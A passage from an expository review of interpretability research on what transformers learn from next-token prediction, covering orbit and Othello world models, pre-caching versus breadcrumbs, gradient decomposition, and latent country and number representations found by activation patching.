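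The paper describes the samples as different galaxies and concludes that the transformer behaves as if it has a different law for each. But each sample was a random selection of 1,000 points from the same test set. The formulas more likely differ because no short formula fits the predictions well, and the search finds a different poor fit each time.

Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but a heavier planet also takes more force to accelerate, and the two effects cancel. A planet's mass therefore has almost no effect on its orbit, and a perfect predictor of orbits does not need it. The oracle was given the masses, so comparing it with the transformer on Newton's full state was not entirely fair.

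Vafa and colleagues address much of the problem of missing masses. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removes the planet's mass. In the larger force test, they gave the transformer two correct forces from each test system during fine-tuning. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements reveal both masses, and the symbolic regression still produced an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ. So the missing masses can't account for all of the failure.

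But a model that fails the test may know Newton's law and not recognise that it applies. The researchers gave three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of planets in simulated systems and the size of the force at 2% of those positions. They asked the models to fill in the missing numbers without saying that these were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training data certainly included Newton's law.

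### Kepler's variables or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the experiment's design prevented the transformer from learning Newton's law. A transformer starts with a random vector for each of the 7,000 bins, so it has no information about which bins are next to each other. The researchers examined the trained model that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that the best linear map from these vectors to the true coordinates explained only 86% of the variation. They argue that a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance without an accurate map of space. However, the model's predictions were accurate to a small fraction of an orbit's size, so it must have learned the order of the bins fairly well somewhere in the network, perhaps in a nonlinear form.

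They then trained transformers on simulated orbits using exact coordinates instead of bins. They added noise to the earlier positions during training so that the networks would learn to handle small errors in their own predictions. With 100 positions in the context, linear probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The networks with longer contexts also predicted future positions more accurately.

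The long-context result supports the latent-concept account. The ellipse stays constant throughout a sequence but isn't written in it, and combined with the current position and direction of travel, it is enough to predict every later position. The networks appear to have inferred a hidden variable, though not the one Newton's theory would use. In Simplex's work on other processes, networks also encoded what they needed for prediction, which wasn't always a description of the causes. The results of Vafa and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that accurate prediction leads a network to the underlying laws than against the idea that networks infer latent variables.

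The two-position result is less convincing. Over a short interval Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

The acceleration, and so the force, is therefore roughly a linear combination of three positions. The network receives two of them and predicts the third. If its internal vectors hold all three, a linear probe can estimate the horizontal and vertical components of the force even if the network never calculates them. Activation patching could test whether the network calculates them, but Liu and colleagues rely on linear probes.

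### Adding a loss for the next hidden state

If ordinary training doesn't reward keeping the full state, adding a loss that does can test whether this matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trains a small second network alongside the transformer. This network receives the transformer's final-layer vector at one position and the token that comes next, and predicts the final-layer vector at the following position. A further loss compares the token probabilities that the predicted and actual vectors produce. The second network isn't needed after training.

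The paper proves that if the transformer and the second network minimise their losses perfectly, each vector must be a belief state, meaning that it contains everything in the context that helps to predict later tokens. On the five-position line, for example, positions 4 and 5 need different vectors because R is illegal at 5. Positions 3 and 4 allow the same tokens, so next-token loss alone would let them share a vector. But R leads from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5, and the second network can't predict two different results from the same vector and token. Positions 3 and 4 must therefore have different vectors, and the same argument then applies to 2 and 3.

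Ordinary training provides no such guarantee, although Shai and colleagues did find belief states in networks trained only to predict the next token.

The researchers compared their method, NextLat, with ordinary training and with multi-token prediction, in which the network learns to predict several later tokens directly. One benchmark uses turn-by-turn directions for random taxi journeys through Manhattan, where the hidden state is the taxi's location on the street map. In another, Countdown, the network has to combine several numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The table gives results for the longest prediction horizon shown for each benchmark, which is eight steps for the taxi routes and Countdown and two for the language models.

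| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Multi-token prediction | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid taxi routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid taxi routes with random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Same continuation after different routes to one place | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Countdown problems solved | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Average accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter language models | 58.8% | 58.7% | 59.2% |

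All the methods chose a legal next turn 100% of the time, so the usual test of prediction would not have shown how they differed on taxi routes. NextLat was also the only method to solve nearly all the problems in every version of a path-finding task, where the network has to look ahead to choose the right branch at the start.

Multi-token prediction produced much of the same improvement on detours and Countdown. A large part of the benefit may therefore come from training the network to predict further ahead, whether the target is a hidden vector or a token. But predicting hidden vectors seems to help more than predicting tokens when the horizon is short. With a horizon of one, NextLat solved 54.8% of Countdown problems, compared with 39.2% for multi-token prediction.

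The results for language models are much weaker. The two-step version of NextLat gained 0.4 percentage points over ordinary training, with no consistent improvement across tasks, and the one-step version gained nothing. NextLat was also slightly worse at predicting the next token of ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that larger models may benefit more, but they haven't shown this.

In next-concept prediction, a "concept" is a pattern in the model's internal vectors, averaged over a group of four tokens. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, build a vocabulary of these patterns. Their model predicts the next group's pattern and uses it to help predict the tokens. A pattern need not correspond to a topic, task or author, and the method doesn't require one vector to contain everything relevant to the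 future. Average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.1% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only from 47.5% to 47.6% when they adapted an existing 8-billion-parameter model. In a smaller model that already had the extra layers, adding the new losses raised accuracy from 39.6% to 40.3%, but an ordinary model with two more layers reached 40.1%. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, instead group words that express the same idea, such as "mom" and "mother", and report better performance when the type of text changes.

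Gains like these show that ordinary training can miss solutions that generalise better, even when the network could represent them. This is clearest for NextLat on Countdown and the taxi routes, because the transformer's architecture stays the same. The gains are weaker evidence that an incomplete state was the problem, because NextLat also gives the network more feedback from each training sequence, which could improve performance in other ways, and the paper doesn't study the structure of the resulting vectors. Even with the extra loss, different routes to the same place led to the same continuation only 71% of the time, so the network's behaviour still depended partly on how the taxi got there.

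## What the backward pass trains each position to predict

NextLat changes the training objective so that a network keeps information it will need later. In ordinary training, the losses on later tokens already encourage this to some extent. According to the context-prediction account, this is why transformers learn about more than the next token. Whether that explanation is right depends on how much of what a network computes comes from those later losses, and how much it would have learned without them.

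### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

In the four-token text "Maria lost her keys", training scores three predictions: "lost" at position 1, "her" at position 2 and "keys" at position 3. Knowing that Maria is usually a woman's name helps to predict "her" rather than "his" at position 2, but it doesn't help to predict "lost" at position 1.

Suppose the network computes a number h at position 1, currently 0, that could come to represent "woman's name". Position 2 gives half its attention to position 1, so it receives 0.5h and adds this to the score for "her". If "his" is the only alternative and has a fixed score of 0, the probability of "her" is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5h)), which is 0.5. The backward pass works through these steps in reverse:

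1. For small changes, the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit added to the score for "her".
2. The score rises by 0.5 for each unit added to h, so the loss falls by 0.25 per unit of h.
3. The value of h depends on the weights that processed "Maria", so training adjusts those weights to increase h.

If the adjustment raises h to 0.25, the probability of "her" rises to 0.531. The network has started to detect women's names at position 1, although this does not improve its prediction there.

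The gradient from the loss for "keys" can also reach position 1, either directly or through position 2 if the network has enough layers. A text with 64 predictions has 64 pairs of a position and its own loss, and 2,016 pairs of a position and a later loss, though these counts don't measure how strong the gradients are. But the last layer's output at a position affects only the prediction made there, because no other position uses it.

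### A dispute about what training rewards

Two participants in an online forum discussion drew opposite conclusions from this arrangement. One argued that language models learn only next-token prediction, and that any apparent anticipation of later tokens is just a means of predicting each next token better. The other replied that only a tiny part of the network trains exclusively on the next token. The rest, this critic argued, trains on "conditioned future informativity", meaning how useful a position's vector will be for predicting whatever comes later, given the context so far.

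Every gradient starts from a next-token loss, so the defender asked what the vector was supposed to be informative about other than the next token at some position. Training on all positions of a text at once is only an efficient way to train on many shorter texts. The critic asked which token a middle layer is trained to predict, and argued that there is no single answer. A sum of next-token losses may also reward something that none of them would reward alone.

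The two agree about the mechanics, and the defender is right that training on all positions at once doesn't change the objective. If we split the text about Maria into "Maria lost", "Maria lost her" and "Maria lost her keys", and scored only the last token of each, the gradients would add up to the same total. But the gradient from the loss on "her" would still flow back to the position of "Maria", so the unchanged objective doesn't imply that each position learns only about its own next token.

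The critic's claim about a tiny part of the network also has a weakness, because the critic counts layers rather than measuring the strength of the training signal. But the critic gave a good reason to expect a bias towards the next token. A position has more recent information than any position before it, and the positions after it no longer need to predict that token. A feature that tracks a name is different, because the name might come up again and the feature can help at many later positions. We can't determine from this argument which kind of feature is more common, so researchers have to measure it.

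### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Probes can partly predict later tokens from the vector at an earlier position. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, set out two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes features at one position that are useful only for predicting later tokens, because training sends gradient from later losses back to that position. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones. For example, recognising that a text is in French helps predict the next word and all the words after it.

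Myopic training separates these explanations. Each position can still read the vectors at earlier positions, but training treats those vectors as fixed. In the example, the loss for "her" could train position 2 to attend to "Maria" and use the information there, but it couldn't train position 1 to compute h. A network trained this way can use breadcrumbs but isn't trained to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues call the difference between its loss and an ordinary network's loss the myopia gap.

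They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. Each position n receives a random number xₙ and a switch. If the switch is off, the correct answer is xₙ. If it is on, the answer is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer transformer can solve this if every position computes the sine of its own number in the first layer and later positions add up the results in the second. A position never needs its own sine for its own answer. Without this preparation, a later position would have to compute ten sines in a single layer.

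With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary network had a loss of 0.0030 and the myopic one 1.03, while always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. Probes found the sine of the current number in the ordinary network after the first layer. With the switch on only 1% of the time, there is a 90% chance that no later position will use a given sine, but the ordinary network still learned to compute it and had a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic one. These results clearly support the context-prediction account, in a task designed to require pre-caching.

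The effect was smaller in natural language. Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's architecture (124 million parameters) from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 for the ordinary network, 3.40 for the myopic one and 5.33 for one that could not use earlier positions. The myopic network kept 94% of the reduction in loss that the ordinary network gained from using earlier positions. They also trained a network that read past vectors from a frozen copy of the ordinary one, so that it could use all its computation for the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that helping with later tokens raises the ordinary network's loss on the current token by only 0.02.

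They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models. But the figure of 0.02 measures how much preparing for later tokens worsens the prediction of the next one, not how much it helps later predictions, and a network with spare capacity could prepare a lot without predicting the next token much worse. The myopia gap of 0.12 seems more relevant, since it means the myopic network typically gives the correct token a probability 11% lower. That isn't trivial, and passages of 64 tokens don't leave much later text to prepare for.

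The gap also grew with size in the Pythia models, which went up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those runs started from weights produced by ordinary training, so they don't measure how well a large model would do with myopic training from the beginning.

The kind of text also affects how much information a network's computation before an output carries about later tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that this information faded steadily for sequences from an artificial grammar but stayed fairly high in a path-finding task, even in networks trained only on the next token. The information could still be a breadcrumb, and a model may not use it. Ma and Rui report in *Where's the Plan?* that only one of their models used its information about upcoming rhymes.

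### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradients

Unlike Wu and colleagues, who compare whole networks, Rofin and colleagues trace individual features. They also identify a way that a model can still learn about later tokens under myopic training.

Choose one vector in the network, at a particular layer and position. Every path that a gradient can take then belongs to one of three groups:

- Direct paths run from the loss on the next token through the chosen vector.
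- Pre-cached paths run from the losses on later tokens through the chosen vector.
- Shared paths avoid the chosen vector altogether. They still affect it, because the network uses the same weights at every position.

Rofin and colleagues call this last effect circuit sharing. Suppose the earlier text continues, "Maria lost her keys and Anna her phone". The token after "Anna" is "her", so recognising "Anna" as a woman's name helps predict the next token. The loss at "Anna" trains weights that also process "Maria". The network will then recognise "Maria" as a woman's name too, even if no later loss sends gradient through that position.

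To calculate the split, they run the backward pass normally and then again with the chosen vector treated as a constant. Whatever disappears from the gradient must have passed through the vector. If Lᵢ is the loss at the chosen position,

direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ(vector fixed)

pre-cached = Σ over later positions j of [∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ(vector fixed)]

shared = Σ over all positions j of ∇Lⱼ(vector fixed)

When we add the three lines, the terms with the vector fixed cancel, which leaves the whole gradient. For example, suppose the gradient for one weight is 5 from the immediate loss, 4 from later losses and 1 from earlier ones, and that fixing the vector reduces the first two to 3 each. The direct part is then 5 − 3 = 2, the pre-cached part is 4 − 3 = 1 and the shared part is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, which add up to 10.

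This split depends on which position we choose. If we choose the vector at "Maria", any pre-caching at "Anna" counts as shared. Later losses can therefore have a large effect on the whole network even if the pre-cached part is small at every position.

### Features that don't help with the next token

Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for the next token if some optimal next-token predictor doesn't compute it. In Random-Random-XOR, for example, the first bit of each group of three is useless for predicting the second bit but essential for predicting the third. A trained network might still use such a feature, because the definition concerns only what the prediction requires.

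They then measure which part of the gradient produced a feature. After training a network, they fit a probe to find the feature's direction. They then repeat the training run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. At each step, they calculate the mismatch as half the squared difference between the feature's current value and its value in the finished network. The influence of each part of the gradient is, to a first approximation, how much its contribution to the step reduces the mismatch.

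Suppose the feature has a value of 1.2 at the current training step and 2.0 in the finished network. If the direct part of the next step raises the value by 0.10, its influence is (2.0 − 1.2) × 0.10 = 0.080. A pre-cached part that raises the value by 0.05 has an influence of 0.040, and a shared part that lowers it by 0.02 has an influence of −0.016. The researchers add up these scores over the whole run. Networks usually train with the Adam optimiser, which carries momentum over from earlier steps, so the researchers keep a separate momentum for each part.

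The researchers checked their reasoning on two artificial tasks with three possible tokens. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens. In Majority, the next ten tokens repeat whichever token was most frequent in the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often came after the token "A". No feature of the context helps predict the random tokens, so both "the most frequent token so far" and "the preceding token is A" are useless for predicting the next token until the tenth position.

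To prevent circuit sharing, the researchers gave the network one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. When they also used myopic training, the first set learned only to predict random tokens. The table gives the average accuracy on the first predictable token over ten runs.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99% |
| No circuit sharing | 100% | 100% |
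| No pre-caching | 100% | 76% |
| Neither | 96% | 76% |

Conditioned Majority needs two steps. Early positions have to record that the preceding token was "A", and later positions then have to find those positions and count the tokens there. The record doesn't help the early positions make their own predictions, and the networks without pre-caching failed to learn the task. In Majority, a later position can count all the tokens itself, so pre-caching isn't necessary.

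Probes recovered both features least reliably from the early positions of networks that had neither pre-caching nor circuit sharing. In the ordinary Majority network, the early feature came mostly from circuit sharing. The weights that learned to count tokens in the second half of the sequence also counted them in the first half, where the count didn't affect the predictions. For Conditioned Majority, pre-caching produced the early feature in the networks without circuit sharing, but the ordinary networks showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary networks had learned a less robust shortcut.

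### What taught the network the Othello board

The Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues studied were worse at telling two boards apart when both had the same legal moves, but they still distinguished many such pairs. Rofin and colleagues explain both findings. They define a square as useful if flipping the disc on it would change which moves are legal. They trained a six-layer transformer on 5.12 million random games and measured the influences for the 16 central squares at every fourth move. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals.

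| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The loss on the next move helped the network learn about useful squares but had no detectable effect on what it learned about useless ones. The pre-cached and shared parts did help it learn about useless squares, so it represented them too, though less well. Consistent with this, linear probes recovered useful squares more accurately than useless ones in every layer, and the difference grew with depth. This evidence doesn't rely on the inductive bias probe, which had given high scores even to untrained networks.

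Most of the learning about useless squares came from the shared part. Using interval midpoints, the shared part accounts for 6.4 of a total of 7.2, compared with 1.8 for the pre-cached part and −1.0 for the direct part. A likely reason is that a square that doesn't affect the legal moves this turn will often affect them on another turn. The next-token account can accommodate this with a small revision. Training would teach the network whatever helps to predict the next token at some position, and the network would then compute it at every position.

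But the shared part also includes pre-caching at other positions, so these scores don't show how much of the board a network would learn from immediate losses alone. Myopic training is a better test. The myopic Othello network trained less stably, never performed as well as the ordinary one, and gave much worse probe results for the board. Part of the difference may be due to the unstable training, but the result still suggests that later losses matter more than the pre-cached scores imply.

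The evidence is weaker than the confidence intervals make it look. The intervals come from a single training run, so they can't reflect differences between runs, and the influences varied a lot between stages of the game.

### Stories and a pretrained model

Rofin and colleagues next trained four-layer language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss over ten runs was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 means the myopic models typically gave the correct token less than half the probability the ordinary models did.

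This gap is six times the one Wu and colleagues found in a much larger network, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that pre-caching matters more in larger models. The type of text may explain some of the difference, since stories mention the same characters repeatedly. Training lasted only 1,000 steps, so part of the gap may also come from the myopic models learning more slowly. It seems too early to say how much pre-caching contributes to ordinary language modelling.

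The experiment is more informative about which features depend on it. The researchers looked at parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and grammatical relations, such as subject and object. Probes recovered these about equally well from both kinds of model, and the direct influence was much larger than the pre-cached one, so a model can evidently learn simple syntax from the next token alone.

The only other feature was how far through the original story a token came. The models saw only 64-token extracts starting at random points, so they had to infer this from the content. In the two middle layers, this feature's pre-cached influence was larger than its direct influence. Position in the story is a latent concept, so here the context-prediction account explains how a network came to make the kind of inference the latent-concept account describes. This is a single feature in a very small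 model, so it can't establish how general the finding is.

Retraining a large model twice would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's vectors down into many components, of which only a few are active at a time. They removed one feature at one position and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed:

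Q = total change at later positions / change for the next token

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and the later ones by 0.10 in total, Q is 5. Across 14,565 features, Q ranged from 0.002 to about 13,711. The feature with the highest Q responds to class and method definitions in code, which can affect a program many tokens later. One of the features with the lowest Q responds to the word "An", which mainly restricts the next word.

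Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes of Q. The features with high Q support the idea that formal text requires pre-caching. However, Q describes what a feature does in the finished model, so we can only infer which losses produced the feature, and the mathematical link between the two assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly.

Rofin and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from a single vector in Gemma. If the model's information about those tokens came mainly from pre-caching, the map should have relied on features with high Q, but it relied on them less than on other features. They regard this as strong evidence that breadcrumbs explain such predictions. But a linear map may miss some kinds of preparation, which weakens the argument. For instance, a feature recording that a bracket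 is open might be essential later without indicating any particular token within the next five.

### Failed predictions about next-token necessity

Small experiments published on a forum in 2026 tested a strict version of the next-token account. Their author proposed that a network's residual stream contains a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires it. The author published numerical predictions for two of the seven types of data before training the networks, so that readers could see any later change to the proposed rule.

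One network was trained to predict paths through small mazes. The next step depends on the current square and the goal, so the rule implies that the network should not retain information about the starting square. The author predicted that a probe's accuracy in identifying that square would be at most 0.10 higher than on an untrained network. Accuracy was about 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, a difference of 0.15.

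The author then weakened the rule to allow for attention copying tokens forward whether or not they are useful. For logs of requests to a website, the revised rule predicted that the network would retain the size of the first response in a visit, which it could copy, but not a running count of large responses, which it would have to compute. The probe recovered the size of the first response, as predicted, but it also recovered the count, with an accuracy 0.22 higher than on an untrained network after adjusting for the position in the log.

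Circuit sharing and pre-caching could both explain such features, but a simpler possibility is that the count does help to predict the next token. A visitor who has already downloaded several large files may well download another, so the count is evidence about the kind of visit. If the count does help, the result would fit the latent-concept account, and the author would have been wrong to label the feature unnecessary.

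These networks had at most 13 million parameters, and it isn't clear how much they had learned about the logs, because their prediction error was about the same on real and shuffled data. The experiments are still a useful warning that it is hard to say in advance which features prediction requires. Rofin and colleagues' definition of a useless feature is easiest to apply in cases such as Othello, where the rules determine the right answer.

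### What a gradient step writes into the weights

In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) translated gradients into tokens to see what the training signal contains. They trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 models to change a single answer, for example to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris". Only the prediction after the prompt's last token contributed to the loss.

For a matrix of weights, the gradient is

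Σ over positions i of xᵢᵀδᵢ

where xᵢ is the vector entering the matrix at position i, and δᵢ is the error signal, which gives the effect on the loss of changing the matrix's output there. For a prompt of n tokens, the gradient is therefore a sum of at most n simple patterns. Each one changes how the matrix responds to inputs that resemble xᵢ.

At the network's output, the error signal is a weighted sum of the token vectors. Each token's weight is its current probability, minus one if it is the target. If the target "Paris" has a probability of 0.01 and "Chicago" has 0.30, training moves the output towards "Paris" with a weight of 0.99 and away from "Chicago" with a weight of 0.30.

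Katz and colleagues traced this signal into the layers that process each position separately, each of which has two matrices. Training adds the incoming vectors to the first matrix or subtracts them from it, which changes how strongly the network responds to similar inputs. It also moves the second matrix's output towards the target token. Katz and colleagues call this mechanism "imprint and shift".

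These experiments show a later loss training an earlier position in a real language model. The signals at earlier positions generally pointed towards the target token too. In the largest GPT-2, the updates were strongest at the subject's name in the early layers and at the last token of the prompt in somewhat higher layers. The network thus learns to supply "Paris" at the position of "Obama", even though the next token there is "grew". The context-prediction account relies on this mechanism. In ordinary training, however, the loss for "grew" would also act on that position, and Katz and colleagues didn't measure which signal would be stronger.

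They also tried to change answers without a backward pass, by writing the target token's vector directly into one matrix. This worked about as well as specialised editing methods on the original prompt, but worse than a method called ROME when they rephrased the prompt. Linking one context to one token is therefore enough to change an answer, but not to make the change generalise well. The simplest next-token account doesn't easily explain that difference, because it treats generalisation as learning such links.

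### Early weights as token statistics

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, calculated what many gradient steps write when training starts from weights close to zero. They analysed transformers that have attention layers but no separate processing at each position. Early in training, all the weights are approximately combinations of three tables of statistics about the training text:

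- The bigram table records how often one token comes immediately after another, compared with what we would expect if all tokens were equally likely to follow.
- The interchangeability table records which tokens tend to come after the same words. In children's stories, "happy" matches "sad" and "excited".
- The context table records which tokens appear anywhere before a given token. Each occurrence of "fish" shares one unit of credit equally among all the tokens before it, so "pond" gets a quarter in "a pond full of fish".

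The formulas also show the order in which the network learns. After s steps with learning rate η, the output weights are approximately sη times the bigram table. The value weights, which determine what attention passes on from earlier tokens, are approximately s(s − 1)/2 × η² times a combination of the context and bigram tables. The weights that determine where to attend grow with the fourth power of η. For five steps with a learning rate of 0.005, the three multipliers are 0.025, 0.00025 and about 0.00000002. The network learns bigrams first because the gradient reaches the other weights only through the output weights, which start close to zero.

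For a three-layer network and texts of 200 tokens, the theorem guarantees the approximation for only about five steps at that learning rate. The approximation lasted much longer when Im and colleagues trained such a network on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. The cosine similarity between the actual weights and the formulas, which is 1 when the two are proportional, stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. Even this was early in learning, because 5.35 is still a poor loss, and the network would get 8.00 by giving all 3,000 words the same probability.

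They also compared the formulas with Pythia-1.4B, a full language model. Early in its training, the similarities between tokens in almost every layer closely matched those the formulas predict from web text. The match then gradually weakened, starting in the earlier layers.

This is the best evidence so far that the next-token account describes how learning begins, provided that "which tokens follow which" includes words that aren't adjacent. The context table lets "pond" raise the probability of "fish" at any distance. Such associations could also be the start of a latent concept, since words that often occur in the same stories will share many of them. But the formulas describe associations between tokens, not a posterior over topics, and they fit less well as the model improves.

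The context table links each token to those that come much later, but these links do not favour the context-prediction account. At this stage, the earlier position passes on little more than its token's identity. Myopic training, as Wu and colleagues define it, would let the network learn the same association, because the value weights count as part of the later position's computation. "Pond" is therefore a breadcrumb here, and pre-caching can begin only once earlier positions have something of their own to compute.

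## Hidden intermediate concepts in large language models

The token-statistics formulas that Im and colleagues derived fitted Pythia less well as training continued. Unlike with Mess3 or Othello, researchers studying the finished model have no known hidden state to look for. They can instead ask the model a question whose answer depends on an unstated fact, then look for a representation of that fact inside it and try to change that representation.

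### A country that the prompt never names

In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,". The right continuation is "Ottawa", because each pair links a city to the capital of its country and Oshawa is in Canada. In other versions, the first item is a university or a landmark, or the second is a telephone calling code, but the countries never appear in any of the prompts.

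The prompt has two hidden variables. One is the rule that connects the items in each pair, which would be the latent concept in the Bayesian theory of in-context learning. The other is the country of the last item, Oshawa. A model might reach the right answer, Ottawa, by inferring that Oshawa is in Canada and then retrieving Canada's capital. It might also reach it by going directly from "Oshawa" to "Ottawa", perhaps because the two names often appear in the same documents.

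The prompts covered more than 40 countries, with at least ten cities, ten universities and ten landmarks for each. The main model, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2-27B, reached high accuracy with 20 examples in the prompt.

Hong and colleagues patched individual attention heads to separate the two routes. The heads in an attention layer work in parallel, and each separately determines which earlier positions it reads and what it passes on from them. They ran the model on two prompts that differed in both the country and the kind of answer. The answer to "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence," is "Rome", and the answer to "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa," is "1". They saved a head's output at the last token of the Oshawa prompt and inserted it at the last token of the Florence prompt.

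If the head carries nothing relevant, the model should still answer "Rome". If it carries a finished answer, "1" should become more likely. If it carries the country, later layers should combine Canada with the request for a capital and produce "Ottawa", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. The calling code alone couldn't produce this result reliably, because the United States also uses 1.

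Two heads in layer 24, out of about 1,500 in the model, had an especially strong effect. When the researchers patched the output of these two heads from university-and-code prompts into city-and-capital prompts, the new country's capital entered the model's top ten predictions at least 73% of the time and became the top prediction more than 40% of the time. Without patching, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. In four other combinations that asked for a capital, it reached the top ten in 59% to 69% of cases, although in two of those tests the researchers also patched a pair of heads in layer 35.

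Patching also worked in the opposite direction. When the researchers moved the output of both pairs of heads from city-and-capital prompts to university-and-code prompts, the new country's calling code became the top prediction about 60% of the time. However, there are only nine possible first digits for a calling code, so predicting capitals is a more demanding test.

### Country or memorised answer

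One possible objection is that Gemma had already retrieved "Ottawa" while processing the calling-code prompt, and the patch simply transferred the memorised capital. Hong and colleagues found that the model gave the capitals negligible probability on the unpatched calling-code prompts. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because a middle layer could hold a capital that never reaches the output.

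Their other evidence, which is more useful here, compares the two heads' output on 120 prompts about Italy and Spain. The prompts paired each kind of place (city, university or landmark) with each kind of answer (capital or calling code). The vectors were similar when the country was the same, whatever the kind of place or answer. They would not have been if they mainly encoded the particular city or the requested answer. They could still have encoded "Italian" rather than "Italy", since the two countries have different languages, but a language alone often wouldn't be enough to pick out the right capital from more than 40.

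The heads may have copied the country from an earlier position rather than inferring it themselves. The researchers patched only the last position, so earlier layers could already have identified Canada at the position of "Oshawa". The next token after "Oshawa" is a comma, so identifying the country there would help predict a later token, but the experiment can't show whether this resulted from pre-caching or circuit sharing.

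For the second step, the researchers changed only the kind of answer the prompt asked for. The heads that responded most were mainly in deeper layers, and their vectors grouped by answer type (capital or calling code), not by country. The vectors still grouped this way when the researchers shuffled the answers in the prompt, which kept the answer type but removed any correct rule. The researchers tested this on only one combination of prompts, so the evidence for the second step is weaker.

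The number of examples in the prompt affected how much the model relied on the country. With two examples, the transferred capital still ranked around 1,000th or worse in about 30% of cases after patching, even though the vectors for different countries were already partly distinct. The model seems to have had some information about the country but not yet enough evidence that the task required it.

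### The smaller model

Gemma-2-2B, the model that Rofin and colleagues also studied, had a weaker and noisier version of the same heads. Its accuracy with 20 examples was also much lower:

| First item | Capital | Calling code |
|---|---|---|
| City | 71.7% | 47.5% |
| University | 25.8% | 57.5% |
| Landmark | 66.7% | 23.3% |

These figures don't look like the result of a clean two-step process. If the model had some chance of identifying the country from the place, and then some chance of retrieving the requested fact about it, its accuracy would be the product of the two chances. The capital column would then be the same multiple of the calling-code column in every row, but the multiples are 1.5, 0.4 and 2.9. At least part of the small model's performance must depend on the particular pairing, either because it uses direct associations or because some rules are harder to infer from the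 examples.

Hong and colleagues also built puzzles from 36 companies, in which the company is the unstated link between, for example, a product and a founder. Gemma-2-27B scored between 73.5% and 88.6% with 16 examples. The researchers found six pairs of heads with strong effects, including both pairs that had carried information about countries. These two pairs therefore seem to pass on whatever information the model has about the last item, and are unlikely to store a table of places. Later layers then seem to use that information to answer the question.

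### Hidden numbers

Countries have no natural order, so these experiments can't show whether a model represents similar concepts in similar ways. To test this, Hong and colleagues used tasks with hidden numbers and returned to small transformers trained from scratch, with two layers and one attention head per layer.

In the first task, the network had to work out a number k from examples and add it to a new input. After "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," the answer is 6, because k is 4. The researchers trained networks on 4, 8 or 16 values of k, spaced three apart. For each value, they averaged the second attention layer's output over 200 sequences. The averages lay almost exactly on a line, in order of k, and one direction explained more than 99.9% of the variation between them.

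They then moved the network's internal vector along the line. For example, with the values 1, 4, 7 and 10, moving it to one third of the way from the vector for 1 to the vector for 10 should make the network add 4. The intended answer was among the top three predictions nearly 100% of the time and was usually the top one. This is better evidence than the line itself because it shows that later parts of the network use position on the line as a quantity.

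A network trained on 32 consecutive values of k reached only about 90% accuracy, and the averages formed a small helix instead of a line, with odd and even values on separate arcs. The form of the representation therefore depends on the set of tasks as well as on the concept.

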